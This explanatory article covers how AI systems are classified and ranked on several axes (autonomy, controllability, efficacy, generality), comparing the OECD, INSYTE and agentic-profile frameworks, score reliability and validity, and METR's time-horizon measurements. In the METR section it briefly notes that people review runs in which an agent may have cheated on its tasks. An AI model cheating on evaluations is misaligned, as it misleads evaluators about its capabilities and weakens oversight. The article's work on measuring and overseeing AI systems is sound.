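# Scoring AI systems on several axes and ranking them by the result

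## What it means to score an AI system on several axes

Many researchers, regulators and companies describe an AI system by its position on several axes. An axis is a property on which people can compare systems. For example, autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, and controllability is how readily people can steer, correct or stop it. A system's positions on all the axes make up its profile. Some authors also compute a single number from the profile, called a composite score, and rank systems by it.

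Two systems are hard to rank when one is high on autonomy and low on controllability and the other is the reverse. Calling one of them "more advanced" might mean that it is more capable, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer who adds an approval step before every payment lowers the agent's autonomy without changing its capability. "More advanced" might also mean better, but then someone has to decide which end of each axis is better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight weaken, and they reject full autonomy as a goal except for tightly contained and well-aligned systems. If they are right, raising a system's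 autonomy tends to lower its controllability, and the two changes would partly cancel out in a combined score.

Two real systems can also each score higher than the other on different axes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place four systems on numbered levels of autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. The car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, and the language model scores higher on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rank one above the other overall.

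Older schemes avoided the problem by using a single axis. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars on six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car drives itself under all conditions. Each car has one level, so the levels also rank the cars. In 2024 Morris and colleagues separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it covers. They rated the Go program AlphaGo a "virtuoso" in a narrow field and ChatGPT "emerging" in a broad one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security on frameworks with still more axes, including autonomy, impact and method of data collection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-axis scheme followed in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of it in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

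### Four acts that look alike

A walking guide can describe a route in four different ways: by category ("coastal paths"), by level ("moderate"), by measurement (14 kilometres long) and by ranking (fourth among the ten hardest walks in the region).

These acts support different conclusions. Coastal and forest paths are different types, with no order between them. A moderate walk is harder than an easy one, but nobody can say by how much. A fourteen-kilometre walk is four kilometres longer than a ten-kilometre one. To rank the walks, the author also had to supply a rule for how much climbing makes up for how much distance, perhaps without noticing.

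All four are used to describe AI systems. Modality (text, images, sound) and type of training data are categories. "Autonomy level 3" is a level, the share of test tasks that a system solves is a measurement, and a leaderboard is a ranking. A category such as modality cannot enter a ranking until someone makes a value judgment, for example that video counts for more than text.

The word "measurement" makes it easy to confuse measuring a system with assigning it a level. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) follows the social sciences in using the word for all kinds of scale, including those that only sort things into categories or put them in order. In that sense, assigning a level is a form of measurement. The everyday sense is narrower: measuring means computing a number from what a system did, and assigning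 a level is a separate act.

### Models and systems

It also matters whether the score describes a model or a system. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes whatever surrounds the model: the interface, the tools it can call, the files and accounts it has permission to access, and the people who approve or watch its actions. The terms are used more loosely in practice. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, manually reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus further components, including an interface. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a model becomes a system only with the addition of further components,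 such as a user interface.

The distinction between an AI system and its underlying model can determine who is blamed. Sun and colleagues discuss the AlienChat dispute in China, in which a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system they had built, not the model it ran on.

Some axes describe the model, such as training data, and others describe the whole system, such as autonomy. Feng and colleagues define their levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator to observer, so a level can't be determined from the network alone. The AI Act makes the same division, with "generality" in its definition of a general-purpose model and "levels of autonomy" in its definition of a system. Controllability depends on both, since a stop button is part of the system and a readiness to follow corrections comes largely from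 the model's training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that one model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and environment. A profile that mixes model and system axes but names only the model is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which system the scores describe.

Most published capability scores for agents measure a whole system, even though capability seems the axis most likely to measure the model alone. An agent needs a scaffold (often called a "harness"), the software that feeds the model its context and carries out its actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with the Claude Code scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software tasks,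 and a much narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

The evidence suggests that a good scaffold helps some models more than others, so subtracting a fixed gain would not reliably recover a model's own score. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds with four models on six benchmarks, and the order of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark.

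### Where the numbers come from

A score can come from a person, a language model or a test. An expert-assigned score is a number or level that a person chooses after comparing the system with a written description. For example, an assessor might read about a customer-service agent and put it at autonomy level 2. A model-generated score is one that a language model chooses in the same way. A measured score is a number computed from the system's behaviour, such as the share of 300 tasks it completed.

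In practice, scores come from a mix of sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact match with an answer key, 17.1% on a language model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. A pass rate may look like a plain measurement even when a language model graded every answer, in which case the judge's errors carry over into the rate.

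### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, names three things that might vary between one scoring and the next: the occasion, the edition of the test and the rater. If two assessors read the same file and one puts the agent at level 2 while the other puts it at level 4, the score has low reliability. Writing about AI often uses both this meaning and the engineering one, which describes the system rather than its scores. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers, points out that the US standards agency NIST defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required without failure.

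No single figure settles how reliable a score is. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that there is no universally correct definition of a repetition: the investigator chooses what may vary, in light of how people will use the scores. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how much hangs on the choice. They take results from 22 agent benchmarks, split the variation into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions, and compute

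$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{object}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{object}}$ is the variance among the things being compared, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance that could change their order. Suppose a model works unusually well with one scaffold. The variance from that fit belongs to the object for a buyer choosing between finished systems, because the fit is part of the product, but it is error for a researcher comparing models. Hardy and colleagues find reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed systems, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models inside them.

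Testing on more tasks does little to close the gap. With unlimited tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a}$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance among models and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ the variance due to the fit between model and scaffold. If the second is half the first and the leaderboard uses two scaffolds, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097.

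Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as the property it is named after. According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of American test developers, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores for a given use, and it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, for which the setters chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score may accurately reflect its performance on such questions, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would handle larger numbers.

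High reliability does not guarantee validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. If five assessors all base their view of an agent on the vendor's brochure, they will agree closely. Lee and Harris note that such a bias does not lower a reliability coefficient, and that its variance raises the coefficient if it enters the calculation at all.

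Validity is harder to show for autonomy or reasoning than for length, because autonomy and reasoning are what psychologists call constructs. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a construct can't be measured directly, as a person's height can. The evidence for validity therefore has to be indirect. If several benchmarks all test mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with scores for other properties.

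### When a ranking carries information

A ranking by composite score depends first on agreed definitions of the axes, and definitions of autonomy still differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reserves the word for technical automation without a human in the loop, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for the capacity to act without external direction or control, and Feng and colleagues tie it to the user's role. An agent that works alone for six hours and then waits for a signature could get different autonomy scores under these definitions. Benchmarks have a similar problem. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Wallach and colleagues want debate over what a word should mean to come before, and stay separate from, debate over how to measure it. Otherwise the choice of meaning is hidden in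 scoring rules that few outsiders can read.

The scores also have to be repeatable on every axis in the sum, because noise on one axis adds noise to the total. Users of a ranking can rarely check this. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so for most, a reader cannot tell a small lead from luck.

A composite score is usually a weighted sum, which treats a step on one axis as worth a fixed number of steps on another. But numbered levels show only which is higher, not by how much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up their levels, but doing so would give the Waymo car 14 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13. If generality is counted twice, the two tie at 16, and if it is counted three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. None of these weightings is absurd, so a ranking is worth reporting when it holds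 under changes in weighting of this size.

Finally, a ranking needs to be checked against evidence other than the scores that produced it. Hardy and colleagues test whether their estimates of general model strength, fitted on nine benchmarks, match results on four others that they had left out. They add that a match would not establish validity for every real deployment. Under the *Standards*, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course is not evidence that it can evaluate their teachers. Likewise, a ranking that predicts which agent will repair more software faults would need separate evidence before anyone used it to decide which agent needs closer supervision.

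## Frameworks that classify AI systems along several axes

Organisations that want to apply rules to AI must first decide which systems the rules cover. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed the schemes proposed for this purpose and found three basic designs.

A Switch sorts systems into those that a set of rules covers and those that it doesn't. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a 2020 definition from the engineering association IEEE, under which an AI system must act with some autonomy and adapt to its context. The definition excludes a program that arranges information for a human and never adapts. A Ladder ranks systems on one axis, usually risk. The German Data Ethics Commission proposed a Ladder with five levels in 2018. Systems at the lowest level have negligible potential for harm and need no special measures, while the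 Commission would partly or completely ban those at the highest level. A Matrix describes each system on several axes at once.

The AI Agent Index includes a product only if it meets criteria for autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. These are close to the four axes of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, but the Index uses them as pass/fail tests. For example, its criterion for goal complexity includes making at least three autonomous tool calls, and making thirty counts the same as making three.

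Mökander and colleagues judge the designs on fitness for purpose, ease of use and stability over time, and find that none does best on all three. The Switch is simple, but it draws a sharp line across a continuum. The Ladder works well with new technology, but someone has to assess the risk of every use in advance. The Matrix is the most informative but takes the most work, and its categories may go out of date as the technology changes.

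They also describe the designs as a hierarchy, in which a Switch is a Ladder with two levels and a Ladder is a Matrix with one axis. But a Ladder always puts systems in order, while some axes of a Matrix may have no order. The hierarchy obscures this difference, which matters for ranking.

### Ordered and unordered axes

Mökander and colleagues' main example of a Matrix comes from the OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its framework groups 37 criteria under five headings: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. (Mökander and colleagues describe four headings, with users and impact under "context".) The criteria are questions for policymakers and regulators to answer about a particular system. The answers describe the system but don't give it an overall score.

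Many of the possible answers are categories without an order, such as modality. A system's task may be recognition, event detection or forecasting, and its training data may be structured or unstructured, or come from experts or sensors. Other answers do have an order, such as dataset size and the level of deployment, which runs from pilot through narrow and broad to widespread.

Numbering the answers ranks them only if they already have an order. The OECD divides models into symbolic ones, which follow human-written rules, statistical ones, which learn from data, and hybrids of the two. If an analyst codes these as 1, 2 and 3, the average of a symbolic and a hybrid model is 2, the code for a statistical model, which is meaningless. If the analyst codes the four stages of deployment from 1 to 4, higher numbers at least correspond to wider use.

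An axis is ordered when each level has more of some nameable quantity than the level below. Autonomy is ordered because higher levels involve less human direction, and generality is ordered because higher levels cover a wider range of tasks. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, a system at level 1 masters one specific task, such as a single game. At level 2 it masters a closely related set of tasks, and at level 3 it works across domains that call for different cognitive abilities. The wider range at a higher level need not include the tasks that lower-level systems can do. For example, they place AlphaGo at level 1 and a driverless car, which can't play Go, at level 2.

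### INSYTE

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the University of York and its partners, classifies a system on eight axes, each an ordered scale from level 0 to level 5. The axes come in pairs. Underspecification and adaptiveness describe the system's design, and breadth and depth of functionality describe what it does. Environmental diversity and dynamism describe where it works. Independence from intervention and independence from oversight describe how far it operates without human involvement. Six levels on eight axes allow $6^8$, or 1,679,616, profiles.

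The people who fill in the profile should know the system well, and Porter and colleagues recommend a team with mixed expertise. An online worksheet lists the six descriptions for each axis, and the team chooses one and writes down why. If they are unsure between two neighbouring levels, they can pick the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk.

The level descriptions are hard to apply consistently. On adaptiveness, a level 2 system reacts to multiple known types of change with several predefined tactics. A level 3 system also devises tactics as it runs and sometimes acts in advance, but it handles only "a few, foreseen types" of change. A system could therefore go up a level while coping with fewer kinds of change. On independence from intervention, the table of levels puts a decision-support tool that only informs its user at level 1 and one that directs the user's decision at level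 2, but the accompanying text puts them at levels 2 and 3. Two careful raters could therefore differ by a level if one used the table and the other used the text.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework on systems such as robotaxis, medical triage tools and an air traffic control system. In the first round, four of seven participants said the process took "some effort" or less. After Porter and colleagues clarified the descriptions, all nine participants in the second round did so. Some still found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3, and one asked whether the user of a clinical tool counts as part of the system. The questionnaire covered ease of use and usefulness, but not whether two people would give the same system the same levels.

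The finished profile is a radar chart, in which the eight axes run out from a centre like spokes and a line joins the system's levels. Porter and colleagues describe the chart as a visual summary of a system's "overall capability". Readers may well take a larger shape to mean a more capable system, but the area inside the line depends on the order of the spokes. For levels $r_1$ to $r_8$, it is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 45^\circ\,(r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + \dots + r_7r_8 + r_8r_1)$$

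If a system is at level 5 on four axes and level 0 on the other four, its chart has an area of about 26.5 when the four high axes are next to each other. When high and low axes alternate, the area is zero, because every product of neighbouring scores contains a zero. The chart works better for comparing two versions of a system axis by axis, which Porter and colleagues also propose.

### Can the way a system was trained be an order?

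Underspecification is the INSYTE axis that most needs defending, because it ranks what could be treated as unordered categories. The OECD classifies systems by whether they learn from human-written rules, from data, through supervised learning or through reinforcement learning, without ranking these methods. Porter and colleagues order similar methods by how much of the process from input to output people have specified.

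Porter and colleagues order ways of building a system by how much each leaves open. Hand-written rules leave the least open, followed by supervised learning, where each training example is labelled with the right answer. Semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels, and reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error, come next. Learning from unlabelled data leaves the most open. They reason that a less specified system has to infer more of its intended function, and they treat this as independence from the engineer, parallel to independence from the operator.

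The lower part of the axis is fairly sound because it measures a real quantity, the share of requirements that people have encoded as rules. That share is 100% at level 0, typically over two thirds at level 1, and typically under one third at level 2. But a system with half its requirements in rules fits neither level 1 nor level 2.

From level 3 upwards, the descriptions rely on other quantities:

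| Level | Learning from data | Learning by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mostly labelled data | Fully specified environment, or frequent human feedback |
| 4 | Mostly unlabelled data | Partially specified environment, or infrequent human feedback |
| 5 | High-level objectives, possibly with some learning from data | Partially specified environment, no human feedback |

Labels, environment and feedback can suggest different levels for the same system. Developers typically train a chatbot on unlabelled text, then on example answers written by people, and then with feedback on its own answers. The first stage suggests level 4 and the second suggests level 3.

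A deeper problem is that the absence of labels doesn't necessarily make a system less specified. A simple clustering program that sorts customers into groups learns from unlabelled data, which suggests level 4. AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing itself, in an environment with completely specified rules, which suggests level 3. Yet an engineer can write out the clustering program's whole procedure in a few lines, while nobody could write out how AlphaGo picks its moves.

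So the order is justified as a measure of how much of a system consists of rules written by people, but only up to about level 2. Above that, the type of training is better left as a category. This may not matter much for some of the uses Porter and colleagues have in mind, such as deciding how rigorously to test a system for bias, where it helps just to know that the system learned its behaviour. It matters a great deal for a ranking, because a clustering program would score one point higher than AlphaGo.

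### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose their axes by comparing seven definitions of an AI agent, dating from 1995 to 2024. They found autonomy, efficacy and some form of goal-directedness in all seven, and added generality even though not every definition mentions it.

Each axis has levels from 0 to 5. The autonomy levels adapt the scale for driverless cars, and a capable agent will usually be at level 2, 3 or 4. At level 2, the agent does a range of automated tasks, but the principal (the person or group directing it) must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At level 3, the agent does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At level 4, the agent does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others.

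A rater scores efficacy by judging how much the agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is, then reading the level from a grid that combines the two. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
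| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, each step down or to the right in the grid adds exactly one, so moving from a simulation to a mediated environment counts as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. The axis is therefore already a composite score with equal weights, although it looks like a single measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide and say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They also mention a possible measured score for impact called empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions.

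They assigned levels to four systems themselves and gave a paragraph of reasons for each:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These levels come from the preprint that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel posted in April 2025. The *Nature* version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, keeps the four axes. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news article about that version, covers the same four systems. It reports that Waymo has an autonomy level of 4, that AlphaGo has more autonomy but less generality than ChatGPT-3.5, and that Waymo has less generality than Claude, all of which fits the table.

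AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a simulated game, while Waymo scores 4 because it drives a real vehicle among other people and can't undo its actions. Claude scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy partly because it can operate a computer.

Goal complexity is more open to dispute. An agent at level 2 pursues a single goal through a complex sequence of actions, and an agent at level 3 breaks a complex goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to break down requests when the goals are complex enough. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it only tries to win at Go, a game with more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. They also suggest that the length of a plan could be used to measure the complexity of a goal, and a rater who did this might well score AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5.

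### One axis or two for human control

Porter and colleagues, who read the four-axis scheme while evaluating their own, object that it ignores differences in complexity between physical environments, that its levels do not explicitly include adaptiveness, and that it includes underspecification only at the highest level of goal complexity. They also object that it merges freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight.

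The last objection is the most serious for comparing systems by autonomy. Porter and colleagues point out that a system may need little intervention (a person stepping in) and still need frequent oversight (a person watching), for instance because the law requires it. A robotaxi might complete every trip by itself while a safety driver watches the road. On INSYTE's axes, it would be at level 4 or 5 for independence from intervention and level 0 for independence from oversight. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's single axis, the watchful driver suggests level 2 and the unaided driving suggests level 4, and a compromise score of 3 would reflect neither the oversight nor the lack of intervention.

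The wording of their levels supports the objection. Level 2 depends on whether the principal stays alert, and level 3 on whether the principal supplies decisions. The two usually change together, so a single axis works for many systems, but they can change separately.

One drawback of separating the axes is that they can overlap. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that breadth and depth of functionality are often linked, since a system that handles several tasks also needs deeper processing to coordinate them. This overlap does little harm in a profile that lists each score separately, but adding the scores together counts much of the same thing twice.

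There is no agreed list of axes for classifying AI systems. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), for example, proposes only three: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) combines a Switch with a Matrix. A system must meet minimum requirements to count as an agent, and then gets a position on five axes: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and temporal coherence. Some form of autonomy appears in all of these schemes, including the OECD's, and few if any other axes do.

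### Positions that move

The same language model can summarise articles in an office and support clinical decisions in a hospital, so a single risk label would be wrong for at least one of these uses. This is a reason to track how a system's position on several axes changes, instead of assigning it to a category once and for all.

A system's profile can also change gradually. Suppose a shop lets its support agent look up orders, later lets it issue refunds of up to 20 euros, and finally removes the limit. The agent's profile would then show higher efficacy and perhaps higher autonomy. A company that classifies its systems only at launch would miss all of these changes, because none of them looks like the launch of a new system.

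Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their profiles dynamic because agents can change, and they recommend reappraising each deployment regularly. In their account, memory raises an agent's goal complexity, better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and integration into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply raises efficacy. They leave open how much an agent must change before it counts as a different agent. Porter and colleagues imagine a live chart on the system's interface that would show operators when actual use departs from intended use. They also suggest that an updated system might need a new certificate once it reaches certain levels.

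Tracking does not remove the need for categories. Courts have to determine precisely which systems a law covers, as Mökander and colleagues note, and a regulator that requires a new certificate at level 4 divides systems into two groups, just as a Switch does. A six-level scale also tracks change only coarsely. The shop's agent might gain a good deal of power without changing level, while a new rater who reads the descriptions more strictly could move it down a level even if the agent has not changed.

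### What the authors claim about ranking

The OECD offers its framework as a basis for shared vocabulary, registries of AI systems, sector-specific rules and risk assessment, and does not claim to rank systems. A regulator could use the framework to find every widely deployed system that handles personal data by filtering alone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach meaning to the order within each axis. They say that higher efficacy brings more potential impact and therefore more risk, and that greater autonomy should come with stronger oversight. They don't combine the axes, because each one calls for a different response: autonomy bears on monitoring, efficacy on safety requirements, goal complexity on how to verify what the agent is doing, and generality on whether rules should cover one sector or many. They also say that metrics for the axes still need to be chosen and validated. 凤凰网 concludes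 from the four systems that there is no single scale from less to more agentic.

Porter and colleagues are less consistent. They give no axis priority, though they allow users to do so, and they warn that a higher level is not inherently better. They blame the older levels of autonomy for a culture of always striving for more in the car industry, and they don't want people to read INSYTE that way. But they also say that the charts can show the "comparative sophistication" of different systems, and that regulators and insurers could use them to calculate a "global risk score". They give no formula for such a score. Whoever wrote one would have to decide how many levels of environmental dynamism offset a level of human oversight, and the eight sets of descriptions don't provide that ratio.

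## How autonomy is scored and measured

An autonomy score may describe how much an AI system is allowed to do alone, how much it can do alone, or how much it does alone in use. Two people scoring the same system may therefore be measuring different things. Researchers mostly use levels to describe permission, tests to measure capability, and records of real sessions to measure use.

### Levels of permission

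Porter and colleagues trace the first levels of automation to factories in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the ten-level undersea scheme in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer works out the options, suggests one, and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Above that, it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it has to tell the person afterwards.

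In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the scheme into separate levels for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. They did this because a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest to a person. An air traffic control tool might gather and analyse radar data with almost no human help but leave every decision to the controller. Averaging its four levels would give a middle value that describes none of the functions. They also treated the level as a designer's choice, made after considering factors such as the operator's workload and loss of skill.

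The Society of Automotive Engineers' driving levels went back to one number per system. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number reflects how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and how far a human serves as the fallback. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but a human must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human fallback under the conditions it is designed for. Porter and colleagues note that the car industry now also uses "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of regulatory uncertainty about where level 3 begins.

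Feng and colleagues base their five levels for AI agents on how far the developers designed the agent to operate without user involvement:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but can't edit the agent's work directly |
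| 4 | Approver | Approves actions that the agent may not take alone |
| 5 | Observer | Watches |

To show that the level of autonomy is separate from capability, they give one agent, with a fixed model, tools and environment, the same research request about generative AI in the United States at each level. At level 1, the user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests queries. At level 3, the agent plans the whole project, and a user who doesn't want data analysis yet has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

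A developer may have good reasons to keep a capable agent at level 1. Feng and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes expert work, where unsupervised mistakes have serious consequences, and for users who want to learn a skill. An agent can also have a high level of autonomy but be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues describe one that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision.

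The user in this scheme may also be another AI agent. An agent that consults a second agent at every step could therefore have a low autonomy level with no human involved, so anyone using the level to measure human control has to check who the user is.

### Reading permission from code

Developers set many of an agent's permissions in its scaffold, or orchestration code, which determines when the agent stops to ask a person. Cihon and colleagues score autonomy by reading this code without running the agent. This is cheaper than testing the agent and avoids the risk that it does damage during the test.

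They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes and then agreed on a consensus score. Their agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agreed.

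| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications at the higher level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
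| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The figure for actions was low, even though what an agent can do seems easy to find in its code. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, and a rater who looks only for AutoGen's features will miss these.

One application, GPT-Academic, always consults its user but scores at the higher level on actions, environment and orchestration. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on how much weight the scorer gives human consultation. Cihon and colleagues group actions and environment under "impact", which is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. A composite score that included efficacy alongside this version of autonomy would count the same power twice.

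The code can also be misleading about how much a human is involved. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent seek human input after every step, but if the developer also supplies an automatic reply, the agent may continue without it after a delay. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while many sub-agents work without any human input. Finding out how often a person intervenes would require running the system, because the code shows only what the developer has allowed.

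### What an agent can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete without help, where length means the time a human needs to do the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks where it has no reliable times.

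METR then runs the agent six times on each task. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Suppose that $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The agent would then have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

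A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

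METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an earlier, slower doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up to four months in 2024.

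The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. METR (2026) expanded its tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of the open-ended tasks, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

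Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The order of the models should be similarly robust to this kind of error, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon.

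The gaps between models are harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

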